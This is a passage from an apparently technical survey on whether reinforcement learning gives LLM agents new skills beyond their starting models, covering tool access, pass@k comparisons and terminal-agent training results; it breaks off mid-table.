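Comparing an RL-trained model with its SFT checkpoint instead of the base model can also bias the result against the ceiling claim. SFT may make some of the base model's rare solutions even rarer, and if RL then restores one of them, it will look new. Bansal and colleagues attributed the narrowing they observed to SFT, and Singhal and colleagues report that very long SFT can reduce what a model later gains from RL.

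Comparing an unaided base model with a finished agent exaggerates RL's contribution the most. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rise from 0.0% to 80.6% includes the effects of every stage after the base checkpoint and the removal of format failures. A fairer test would give the base model the action format, through examples or a supplied opening, and then sample many attempts at each whole task. Yu and colleagues did this only for the last few steps. Their results leave little doubt that most base models fail as agents when run unaided, but are much weaker evidence that the models lack the skills needed.

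## What access to a tool adds without further training

A model that can run Python will solve some problems it could not solve in text, even if nobody has trained it to use Python. A trained agent's score therefore includes a gain from having the tool as well as any gain from training. If researchers compare the agent with a model that can only write text, they have to separate the two gains before they can credit RL with the difference.

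### A proof that involves no training

Lin and Xu prove that a tool lets a model generate things it couldn't generate without it. They compare a model that only writes text with the same model connected to an oracle, an outside program that always returns the same output for the same input. When the model writes a call to the oracle, the output enters the model's context, and the model continues from there.

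Their proof uses a problem whose solution requires H(x), where H is a function that assigns every input a random string of m bits. Nobody can work out H(x) without consulting H. With the tool, the model only has to write the call. Without it, the model has to guess the string, and it guesses right with probability 2^(−m). If y* is a full solution that contains the right string, then

q_text(y*|x) = p_tool(y*|x) · 2^(−m)

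Suppose the model with the tool writes this solution half the time and the string has 40 bits. The text-only model then writes it about once in two trillion attempts, so the solution is within the effective support of one and far outside that of the other. (The text-only probability is still above zero, so the proof does not touch the strict reading of the ceiling.)

Lin and Xu present tool access as a way past the theorem that RL cannot leave its starting model's support. But their proof compares the same underlying model with and without the tool, so the model gets the whole benefit as soon as someone connects it.

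Lin and Xu's proof gives weaker support for the claim that a tool does no harm. They argue that a model with a tool can always ignore it, so it can still write every text-only solution. This shows that those solutions keep some probability, but not that they stay likely enough to find. Offering a tool changes the prompt, which can make a good solution less likely.

Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search engines, test suites, external memory and interactive environments. A shell's output after a command corresponds to H(x), since a text-only model would have to guess it. By this argument, a text-only model could not produce most agent trajectories, so outperforming one is very little evidence of what agent training added.

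### Strategies too long to write out

Random functions are artificial. A text-only model could in principle write out every step of an ordinary computation, and Lin and Xu's other theorem is about whether those steps fit within a token budget. They group solutions that use the same algorithm into one strategy. A strategy is in a model's "feasible support" under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out in some trajectory of at most B tokens, counting the prompt, its own writing and the tool's output. The code for a loop takes a few dozen tokens whether the loop runs ten times or ten million times, but writing out its steps in text takes more tokens the longer it runs. So for any budget, a large enough problem will exceed it when worked out in text but still fit when written as code.

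One of their examples asks about polygons with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. For how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, does such a polygon exist? The model reasoned in text that this comes down to whether

m·arcsin(x/2) + n·arcsin((1−x)/2) = π

has a solution between 0 and 1 other than 1/2. It then wrote fewer than 30 lines of Python to check all 10,000 pairs, and got 940. Even at 20 tokens per pair, the same search in text would take 200,000 tokens, and the experiments allowed 16,384.

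The theorem rules out this strategy for a text-only model, but the model could still reach the answer another way. The program only checks signs near x = 0, 1/2 and 1, which essentially depend on whether n exceeds 6, m + n exceeds 12 and m exceeds 6. A text-only model that found these conditions could count the pairs in a few lines. So a model's failure to solve a problem in text doesn't prove that the problem needs a tool.

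### Four conditions on competition problems

The clearest way to separate the effect of tool access from that of training is to test a model before and after RL, each time with and without the tool. Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with continued pretraining on mathematics. To give the model the tool before RL, they only added a prompt saying that it could write Python and that an executor would return the results. They trained the other version with RL on about 38,000 problems, allowing two rounds of tool use at first and four by the end. They compared pass@k on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the easy and hard parts of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

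Running code raised pass@k well above text-only reasoning on all four sets. RL improved accuracy, but at large k the model with Python and no RL did best of the four conditions, solving at least as many problems as the RL-trained model. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in text, though at lower pass@k. Bai and colleagues reasonably conclude that code-integrated reasoning can expand a model's capability boundary, but in their experiment the expansion was already present before RL.

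Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, report the four conditions for the two AIME sets and also conclude that models without RL match or overtake the trained ones as k grows. They adapted that part of their report from the earlier study, and several people worked on both, so this isn't an independent replication. Bai and colleagues describe "RL with text" as the tool-trained model without code execution, but Deng and colleagues describe it as a separate model trained by ordinary text-only GRPO. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between the two models that have Python.

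Both papers plot the results as curves, and neither gives the values or the largest k in its text. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a difference of one or two problems could produce a visible lead.

Bai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version of the same model, got 8.1% of single attempts at AIME 2024 problems right in text and 25.8% with Python. Their RL-trained model reached 42.3% with Python. Access to Python therefore accounts for about half of the difference between 8.1% and 42.3%, and training for the rest. This split is rough because the two models went through different post-training.

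How much a tool helps also depends on the task. Bai and colleagues saw large gains in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but hardly any in geometry, even after RL. Code can also run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. In 36% of their trained model's wrong answers on AIME, all the code had run successfully. *ToolLibGen* (2025) also reports that reasoning through programs does not always beat reasoning in text. In *BeyondBench* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy at calculating the mean rose from 84.2% to 97.2% with code, but only to 84.4% with web search.

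### Why Lin and Xu's curves do not cross

Lin and Xu's own experiment seems to contradict the four-condition result. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL and a Python interpreter on 10,000 problems, then compared the trained model with Qwen3-8B reasoning in text, for k from 1 to 256. Omni-MATH-512 is their selection of 512 very hard competition problems.

| Benchmark | Text only, k = 1 | RL and Python, k = 1 | Text only, k = 256 | RL and Python, k = 256 |
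|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

The trained model leads at every k tested. Problems that it solved but the text-only model missed in all 256 attempts make up 15.4% of Omni-MATH-512, and the reverse is true of 1.8%. Its AIME leads at k = 256 are only two and three problems, so chance could explain them much more easily than the Omni-MATH result.

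The two studies are compatible. Lin and Xu compare a model that has both RL training and the tool with one that has neither. Bai and colleagues' curves cross when the untrained model also gets Python, a condition Lin and Xu did not include. Lin and Xu's result shows that a model with both RL and a tool beats a text-only model without RL, but not how much each contributed.

The same objection applies to their finding that the benefit goes beyond calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well an algorithm could solve each problem, and the trained model still led by about 9 points at k = 256 on the least algorithmic ones. RL could have produced some of that lead by improving the model's reasoning in general.

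The token limit probably widens the gap too, because both models had to finish within 16,384 tokens and reasoning in text usually takes more tokens than reasoning with code. Bai and colleagues' trained model averaged about 1,700 tokens per answer with code, while a text-only reasoning model of similar size averaged 13,800 and was more accurate.

Using a tool more does not necessarily make a model more capable. When Lin and Xu changed the training to favour early code, the model's average number of code runs per response on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and its first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000. Its accuracy stayed about the same.

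### Models that ignore the tool

Giving the starting model a tool is a fair test only if the model uses it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used its tool readily. Bai and colleagues found code in more than 85% of its responses from early in RL, which they attribute to the large amount of code that mathematical models see in earlier training. So the gain they measured without further training still depended on what the model had already learned.

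Other models behave very differently. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, offered Python to two Qwen3 models that developers had already trained to reason at length in text. The 4-billion-parameter model called it 0.07 times per attempt on average, and the 30-billion-parameter model practically never did. Cheng and colleagues then trained both on another model's tool-using solutions, followed by RL. Their results on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, fill in all four conditions for single attempts:

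| Model | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 4B, after SFT and RL | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 30B, before training | 66.0% | 58.0% |
| 30B, after SFT and RL | 71.0% | 82.5% |

Before training, both models did worse when offered a tool. The larger model's pass@4 also fell, from 79% to 68%, a kind of loss that Lin and Xu's proof does not rule out. Cheng and colleagues think the tool prompt disrupts the models' reasoning, since the models made almost no tool calls.

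Occasional calls could also be useless. On one counting problem, the 30-billion-parameter model derived 75.625 in text, though a count must be a whole number. It then made a single call to check its work, but wrote the same mistaken assumptions into the program. Integer division dropped the fraction, and the model answered 75. The trained model used code throughout and got the correct answer, 88.

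The effect of a tool on an agent's score also depends on training, so one can't subtract a fixed amount for it. Access to Python lowered the smaller model's score by 4.0 points before training and raised it by 12.8 points afterwards. Much of what the model gained from training was knowing when to compute and how to use the result.

It is less clear that RL produced the gain with Python. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, SFT alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score with Python on HMMT 2025, another competition, from 58.3% to 82.5%. The full recipe, which adds RL after SFT, reached 86.7%. On BeyondAIME, the same SFT raised the score only from 50.3% to 53.3%, while the full recipe reached 71.3%, so most of that gain apparently came during RL.

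Even there, the comparison doesn't measure what the untrained models could do with many attempts. At 0.07 calls per attempt, the smaller model would make about 18 calls in 256 attempts, and some of those might lead to solutions. The larger model would make about one, so sampling it would mostly test its text-only reasoning. A defender of the ceiling could reasonably ask for the models to be tested with worked examples of tool use in the prompt before accepting that they lacked the skill.

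### The same tool for both models

If both models have the same tool, its contribution cancels out. Take a trajectory τ with states s_t, actions a_t and observations o_t. Its probability under the trained model is

P_θ(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) · P(o_t|s_t, a_t)

The second factor is the environment's response to an action, and it is the same whichever model acted. Dividing by the probability of the same trajectory under the starting model q leaves

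P_θ(τ) / P_q(τ) = Π_t π_θ(a_t|s_t) / q(a_t|s_t)

When both models have the same tool, the environment's factor cancels, and the comparison depends only on the models' choices of action. If the starting model has no tool, that factor does not cancel, and the comparison can show a very large gain even when training has changed nothing.

The effect of tool access cancels out only if both models also use the same harness and limits. One 4-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 29.3 tool calls per attempt on BeyondAIME. It would have had to stop long before it finished under Bai and colleagues' training limit of four rounds. A starting model limited to four turns is at the same disadvantage when compared with an agent that may take fifty.

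Taking the tool away from both models is not a fair alternative. Bai and colleagues' trained model did much worse without code execution. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on tool-using solutions alone cut the smaller model's text-only accuracy from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, the model still wrote programs, made up their output and often ran out of tokens. Mixing text-only solutions into the training data reversed most of the decline.

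Better results from RL with tools are also compatible with a pretraining ceiling. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that RL with coding tools beat text-only RL from the same base models, but suggests that its method cannot reliably extend reasoning beyond what the model acquired in pretraining.

Mathematics with Python is a fairly easy test of agentic skill, because a model that uses the tool badly can often still reason its way to the answer. That is harder on search tasks, for which Zhai and colleagues gave their starting and RL-trained models the same tool and the same limit on turns.

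## Repeated-sampling comparisons on multi-turn tasks

Researchers can compare two agents that have the same tool by repeated sampling, as they do with models that only write text. But an agent's attempt can last one turn or fifty, so the comparison has to fix the number of turns allowed per attempt as well as the number of attempts. Zhai and colleagues therefore define Pass@(k,T) as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may use at most T turns. They estimate it by applying the usual pass@k formula to attempts run under the limit T. At T = 0 the model has to answer without the tool, so the measure reduces to ordinary pass@k.

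Extra attempts can't always make up for missing turns. In the example of the film director's nationality, an agent with only one search would have to guess the director's name. If it guesses correctly once in 10,000 tries, 64 one-search attempts have about a 0.6% chance of including a correct guess. An agent with two searches may well succeed on its first attempt.

Extra turns don't always help either. Zhai and colleagues prove that Pass@(k,T) never falls as T rises, but the proof assumes that an agent given extra turns behaves as it would have without them. In their experiment, the starting model got 31.6% of single attempts right on one type of question when allowed up to two searches, but 18.6% when allowed up to five.

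### An experiment with 200 training questions

The experiment starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Zhai and colleagues test the model on 100 problems of each of three types. The mathematics problems allow no tool and serve as a control. The other two types come from a question set called HotPotQA. Each of these questions comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the relevant facts, and the model's only tool is a keyword search that returns one paragraph per search. "Comparison" questions require facts about two things named in the question, so the model can write both searches at the start. In "bridge" questions, the second search depends on what the first one returns.

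They trained two versions of the model on the same 200 HotPotQA questions, half of each type. One was trained by SFT on a constructed demonstration for each question, and the other by GRPO, with eight attempts per group and a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer. They then sampled 64 attempts per problem from each model. The table gives the number of problems each model solved at least once, with up to five searches where the tool was available.

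| Problem type (100 of each) | Starting model | After SFT | After RL | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, the starting model is slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The curves cross at around four attempts, and by 64 the RL model leads 81% to 77%. This reverses the usual pattern, seen in Yue and colleagues' text-only experiments, where RL helped with few attempts and the starting model caught up with many. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do. SFT on the same questions lowered the score at 64 attempts to 73%, so they attribute RL's gain to learning from the model's own attempts rather than to seeing the questions.

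### Is five against one enough?

The starting model and the RL model differed on six bridge questions, with the RL model solving five and the starting model solving one. If RL made no real difference, each of the six would be equally likely to favor either model, and the chance of at least five favoring the RL model would be (6 + 1)/2⁶, or about 0.11. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is twice that, or about 0.22.

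When the bridge and comparison questions are pooled, RL gained ten and lost two (p of about 0.04 on the same test). This is the best statistical evidence for a gain, but it combines two types of question that Zhai and colleagues expected to behave differently. Their comparison of RL with SFT is also stronger than the one with the starting model. RL solved nine bridge questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved one that RL missed (p of about 0.02). However, "the same data" here means only the same questions. The SFT run took 12 minutes and made three passes over 200 formulaic demonstrations, while the RL run took 55 hours and learned from 16,000 attempts. The result shows that this SFT recipe narrowed the model, but it doesn't show that RL widened it.

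Zhai and colleagues also report bootstrap intervals, which they take to rule out sampling noise. Their bootstrap redraws the 64 attempts at each question but keeps the same 100 questions, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other questions. It also tends to undercount the questions solved, because a question with no successes can't gain one in a redraw, while a question with a single success loses it in more than a third of redraws. The RL model solved 81 bridge questions, but because of this bias the 95% interval for that count runs from 74 to 80. The average redraw gives 77, which implies that the model solved roughly ten or more of the 81 questions in only a few of the 64 attempts.

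The mathematics control gives a better idea of how much such totals can vary. After SFT on search demonstrations, the model solved five mathematics problems that the starting model had missed, and lost none. Demonstrations of keyword search are unlikely to have taught it mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues do not treat the mathematics differences as meaningful. The four-point lead on bridge questions is no larger than that five-problem gain, and it also depends on the checkpoint tested. After 850 of the 1,000 training steps, the RL model solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the starting model. A second RL run, with an added reward for exploration, stopped early at step 700 and also reached 78.

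### The lead does not depend on a second search

The results for bridge questions at k = 64 do not fit the idea that RL taught the model to connect one search to the next. If it had, the model's lead should be small or absent when the agent can make at most one search.

| Searches allowed | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 71% |
| 2 | 76% | 72% | 80% |
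| 3 | 76% | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

The RL model leads by six points with no search and by four with one. Zhai and colleagues note that both models stop improving much after two searches, so RL did not teach longer chains of searches. The starting model also solved 67% of the questions with a single search, though in principle they need two. It may have remembered some answers, and others are easy to guess after reading one of the paragraphs.

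Guessing is a more serious problem on the comparison questions, since the answer is often one of the two things named in the question. With no search at all, the SFT model answered 67% of them correctly at least once in 64 attempts. For such questions, pass@64 partly measures how much a model's answers vary between attempts. The RL model's searches varied slightly more than the starting model's, with an average of 45.5 distinct search sequences per bridge question against 40.1. Greater variety could by itself lower accuracy at k = 1 and raise it at k = 64. Sampling the starting model at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random, would test this explanation. Zhai and colleagues used a single temperature and list testing a range of temperatures among the most important missing checks.

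Their reading of individual attempts gives the claim some support. On all five bridge questions that only the RL model solved, the starting model had found the paragraph containing the name it needed, but then reworded the first question, wrote too specific a query or picked the wrong name. The RL model copied the right name into its next search. RL may well have improved this step from one search to the next, but five selected cases can't establish how often it did.

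Zhai and colleagues call the result capability expansion, which they define as solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve at any sampling budget. But they explain it as a reweighting of strategies the starting model already had, "without meaningfully enlarging the underlying strategy set". Reweighting can't produce expansion by their definition, because a strategy the starting model sometimes uses would eventually appear with enough attempts. At most, the experiment shows that some solutions were too rare to find in 64 attempts and that RL made them more common. That would still count against the effective-support reading if the budget is set at 64.

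### Larger gains on coding, tool use and navigation

In a later paper, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much bigger differences. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits programs, sees test results and revises. BFCL tests whether it calls software tools correctly, and in InterCode-SQL it queries databases. They also used the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench.

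With the full number of turns, the RL models lead at every number of attempts tested, up to k = 128. The same holds for two other RL algorithms, PPO and GiGPO, and for two models outside the Qwen family. Zhu and colleagues plot these results, including those on Terminal-Bench, as curves without stating the values. They give exact figures only for k = 8, where they varied the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the starting model and the model trained with GRPO.

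| Benchmark, model size | Starting model, quarter of turns | RL, quarter of turns | Starting model, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4B | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| FrozenLake, 8B | 34.0 | 31.9 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 4B | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 8B | 42.8 | 31.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BFCL, 4B | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| BFCL, 8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
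| InterCode-SQL, 4B | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| InterCode-SQL, 8B | 29.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

With all turns available (70 for FrozenLake, 24 for BFCL, and 10 each for DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL), RL leads by between 4 and 20 points. With a quarter of the turns, it never leads and trails by 11 points in one case. The gains also become inconsistent on Terminal-Bench when turns are scarce. The shorter limits did not remove RL's lead simply by making tasks impossible. A single correct program or query can solve any task in DeepCoder-MT or InterCode-SQL, and scores on FrozenLake and BFCL remained well below the highest that the shorter limits allowed.

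It would be tempting to conclude that RL can only help over long interactions, but changing the training removed the reversal. Zhu and colleagues trained another set of models with turn limits that varied from task to task, from a tenth of the full number upwards. With GRPO, these models beat the starting model at a quarter of the turns in all eight rows of the table, by about 3 to 7 points, and did slightly better than ordinary RL with all turns. Ordinary RL had always allowed the maximum, so it gave the model no reason to finish early. (On single actions, they find that the ordinary RL models are better mainly after something has gone wrong, which would also make spare turns more valuable.)

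RL doesn't always make agents use more turns. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), the median number of steps on DeepSWE fell from 150 before RL to 98 after it. A limit of around 100 steps would therefore have favoured the trained model.

Zhu and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to chance than those of Zhai and colleagues, because the leads are larger and recur across benchmarks, algorithms and model sizes. Guessing is also less of a worry, because a random program is unlikely to pass its tests. But 128 failed attempts only rule out success rates above about 2.3%. At that rate, nearly a third of the 16-attempt groups that GRPO drew in this study would contain a success, which would give RL plenty to amplify.

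The sampling settings may also have held the starting model back. The model could choose any token during training, but for evaluation Zhu and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.6 and set top-p to 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together account for 90% of the probability. The starting model can therefore never produce a solution that needs a discarded token, but RL could have found that solution in training and made the token probable enough to be kept. The RL models were evaluated with the same cutoff, but it can still hide rare solutions that the starting model has, which the comparison is meant to detect.

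### Search and software agents

*KARL* (2026) also concludes that RL did more than sharpen existing abilities. The paper describes training GLM 4.5 Air, already a capable agent, to search document collections. On TREC-Biogen, which grades answers instead of marking them right or wrong, it compares the best score among k attempts. After three rounds of training, the model's average best score from two attempts exceeded the starting model's from sixteen. That is a big shift, but it doesn't mean that any particular question became solvable, since a more complete answer to an easy question also raises the average.

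*KARL* reports results for individual questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark. Of the training questions that the starting model failed in all 16 attempts, the trained model solved 37.2% at least once but not every time. The developers had excluded these questions from RL, so the model could not have learned their answers from it. But the starting model would have solved some of them if given another 16 attempts. If it answers a question correctly 5% of the time, it has a 44% chance of failing all of the first 16 attempts, and then a 56% chance of solving the question at least once in the next 16. *KARL* does not report a second sample from the starting model, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the 37.2% came from RL.

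Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025), PPO training raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success on FrozenLake, a simple game, from 8.1% to 22.8% but lowered its pass@8 from 32.8% to 30.1%. On Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, PPO training from the same starting model raised pass@8 from 25.8% to 35.9%.

For software work, there is less evidence comparing RL-trained models with their starting models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after RL on code repair. In a multi-turn harness, average accuracy rose from 49.8% to 50.8% and pass@4 from 64.2% to 65.0%, or about four of the 500 tasks. This is close to a null result, but the RL had trained the model to write repairs without an agent loop, and it barely changed single-attempt accuracy either. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) samples up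 to k = 32 on the same benchmark and finds that the advantage of RL with added guidance over RL without it grows with k. That suggests the training method affects how many tasks a model can solve in repeated attempts, but it doesn't show whether either version solves tasks that the starting model can't.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* gives some reason to expect that coding agents' starting models would solve more tasks with more attempts. Before RL, the median failed run on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the required change. Many of those runs may have been one correction away from success. That correction could still be the hard part, and without repeated sampling nobody knows how often the model would have made it.

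### Higher pass@64 from random rewards

The strongest challenge to reading a pass@k gain as a new skill comes from an experiment with random rewards. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a form of RL that rewards a model for predicting what it will observe after an action. As a control, they replaced the reward with a random 0 or 1. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as Zhai and colleagues did, and tested on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

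Training with coin-flip rewards raised pass@64, the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts, from 56.2% to 87.2%, slightly above the 83.9% reached with the real reward. Training with the real reward gave a higher success rate on single attempts, 37.3% compared with 30.4%. When Che and colleagues removed the list of valid actions from the prompt, the starting model solved 1.1% of tasks within 64 attempts, and the model trained with coin-flip rewards solved 74.1%. Random rewards also raised pass@64 by 14.3% on VisualWebArena, a benchmark of website tasks.

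A coin flip carries no information about which actions work, so the model almost certainly knew most of what it needed beforehand. Training changed its behaviour instead. When the model had the list of valid actions, the share of steps on which no action went through fell from 63% to 20% over training, and the share spent repeating the same cycle fell from 25% to 2%. Without the list, no action went through on 98% of the starting model's steps, so hardly any of its 64 attempts tested whether it could do the chores.

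On the effective-support reading with a budget of 64, coin-flip training counts as exceeding the ceiling, because the model reached solutions that it had not reached before. The same result suggests, on the practical-skill reading, that the starting model already had the skill but did not show it in 64 attempts. The gains that Zhu and colleagues report could reflect either new skill or skill that the starting model already had. Running a coin-flip control on their benchmarks would help distinguish the two, as would giving the starting model a few worked examples of valid actions.

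### Attempts and problems needed to settle it

Every model in these comparisons whose earlier training is known had some post-training before the RL run, so none of the results directly measures a ceiling set by pretraining. Earlier tuning can bias the comparison either way, because it can leave less for RL to add or suppress solutions that RL then restores. Sampling the base model as well, with examples of the action format, would distinguish between these possibilities.

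Researchers need to test more questions to learn whether RL leads on average at k = 64. If RL really gains 5% of bridge questions and loses 1%, as it did in the sample that Zhai and colleagues drew, a test on about 300 questions would have roughly an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. Researchers would also have to repeat the training run several times, because testing one run on more questions can't show whether that run was lucky.

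Testing whether particular solutions were out of reach requires many more attempts at fewer problems. Zhai and colleagues' training made 16,000 attempts in total. If the starting model failed that many times at a single question, its success rate would be below about one in 5,000, with 95% confidence. Only the 23 bridge questions it had already failed would need the extra sampling. At the speed Zhai and colleagues report, this would take roughly 6 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, and somewhat longer if every attempt used all five searches. The test should leave every token available, try more than one temperature and count an answer only if the agent has found both relevant paragraphs. If the starting model still never solved a question that several RL runs solved reliably, that would be good evidence against the effective-support reading.

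The same test is possible for software agents, but it takes a lot of compute. Ruling out a success rate above one in a thousand requires about 3,000 attempts with no successes. *No Second Run* reports 91,000 tokens per trajectory, so each task would need about 270 million tokens. Researchers would therefore have to pick a handful of tasks that the trained model solves nearly every time and the starting model has never solved.

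## Which training stage supplies coding and terminal skill

Running a coding agent thousands of times on each task is too expensive for most researchers, so they usually compare checkpoints instead. They add or remove one training stage, keep the rest fixed, and measure how the score changes. This can show which stage raised the score, but not whether the model could already solve the extra tasks occasionally without that stage.

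Most of these comparisons use Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench. A Terminal-Bench task consists of an instruction, a container to work in and tests that the agent doesn't see. SWE-bench also runs tests on the agent's fix to a repository. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so each task counts for 1.1 percentage points. If the tasks are treated as a sample of terminal work, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. The same score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, has a standard error of about 2 points. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench repaired 28 of the tasks in version 2.0, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable.

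The harness also affects scores. Claude Opus 4.6 gets 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one harness and 70.1% in another. A model trained in the test harness therefore has an advantage that has little to do with terminal skill.

### T1, step by step

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe RL for a terminal agent in unusual detail. They started from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token. They call it the base model, but they ran it with a chat template that has a setting for explicit thinking, so it had almost certainly already been post-trained.

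The 15,000 training tasks are synthetic, and none come from Terminal-Bench. An automated pipeline took an existing task, added steps to its reference solution, and rewrote the container, tests and instruction to match. It kept the new task only if the reference solution passed the tests in a fresh sandbox. The agent sees neither the solution nor the tests. It issues shell commands and reads the output until it finishes or reaches a limit. The paper gives inconsistent turn limits, with more than 300 in the abstract, 60 in the description of the evaluation and 500 in the analysis of failures. Attempts during training were typically much shorter, though their length grew from about 10 turns to 21.

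The reward is P/20, where P is the number of checks the agent's work passes. Yang, Shi and colleagues use the number of checks passed rather than the fraction because their harder tasks tend to have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1.

The algorithm is PPO, with one attempt per task, so there is no group of attempts to compare as in GRPO. Instead, a second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the trajectory so far. With the settings in T1, the advantage of token j is

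A_j = r − V(s_j)

where r is the final reward and V(s_j) is the critic's prediction just before the token. Suppose an attempt ends with a reward of 0.5. If the critic expected 0.2 when the agent opened the right file, the tokens of that action get an advantage of +0.3. Once the agent has made the main fix, the critic may expect 0.45, and later tokens get only +0.05.

Before RL, the model went through SFT that the paper describes only as similar to rejection sampling, which usually means training on attempts that passed a check. The scores after each stage were:

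| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks solved | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard, tasks solved | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, average partial credit | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

RL supplied almost three quarters of the total gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only about half on the other two benchmarks. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested checkpoints on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps, and 64.0% was the best score, so it probably overstates RL's contribution a little. From step 20 to step 60, the score stayed between 55.1% and 57.3%. The split also depends on the order of the stages. In K2-Horizon, SFT came last and added more than RL did.

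Nearly half of T1's gain from RL came in the first ten updates, which raised its score from 49.4% to 56.2% using about 5,000 attempts. The model probably didn't learn much about Linux in that time. It more likely changed how it used the harness, and it did become far more persistent, averaging 94 turns per attempt in one evaluation compared with 32 after SFT. Most of the improvement was on tasks of medium difficulty, where the share solved rose from 58% to 78%. The share solved rose only from 30% to 33% on the hardest tasks. RL may still have taught new skills later in the run, but that would be easier to judge if the SFT checkpoint had also been given many attempts at each task.

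### Why the all-or-nothing run stalled

RL achieved much less in an earlier run, in which Yang, Shi and colleagues skipped SFT and rewarded the agent only for solving a task completely. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 43.8% to 47.2%, a gain of three tasks, and never reached the SFT checkpoint's 49.4%.

They think that complete successes on hard tasks were too rare to learn from. When every attempt at a task fails, GRPO's advantage is zero. Using a critic does not fix this, because the critic learns to predict zero reward on such tasks, which makes the advantage zero again. Partial credit helps, as it did with Sun and colleagues' puzzles. In *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller model partial credit, and the share of tasks with useful variation in reward rose from 49% to 86%. SFT also helps, by making success more common before RL begins.

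But the stalled run is poor evidence for this explanation. It differed from the successful run in its tasks, starting checkpoint and several technical details, as the T1 paper acknowledges. Its critic also started untrained, and for 30 of the 58 logged steps the critic's predictions added noise to the advantages instead of removing it.

The tasks may have been the problem. They came from a collection that Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built for training terminal agents, described in *TMAX*. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model on the collection, its Terminal-Bench score rose only from 43.6%, almost the same as that of T1's starting model, to 43.9%. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained about 9 points from the same recipe. If a shortage of successes were the main obstacle, these weaker models should have had more trouble than the 27-billion-parameter one. Perhaps a model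 that could already solve 44% of Terminal-Bench had little left to learn from these tasks.

The stalled run may also have used an early version of the collection, since it used 14,601 tasks and the final release has 13,565. Before Ivison and colleagues repaired the tasks, an automated judge found that 76% had tests so weak that an incorrect solution could pass.

Partial credit alone was not enough either. A GRPO run with T1's tasks and reward scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while PPO had reached 56.2% by step 10. RL needs some successes to reinforce, but that doesn't mean SFT must supply them.

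### Smaller models

Most of the experiments with smaller models included no SFT on terminal work before RL. The table gives the percentage of Terminal-Bench tasks solved, on version 2.0 for SETA and version 2.1 for the others.

| Study and starting model | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
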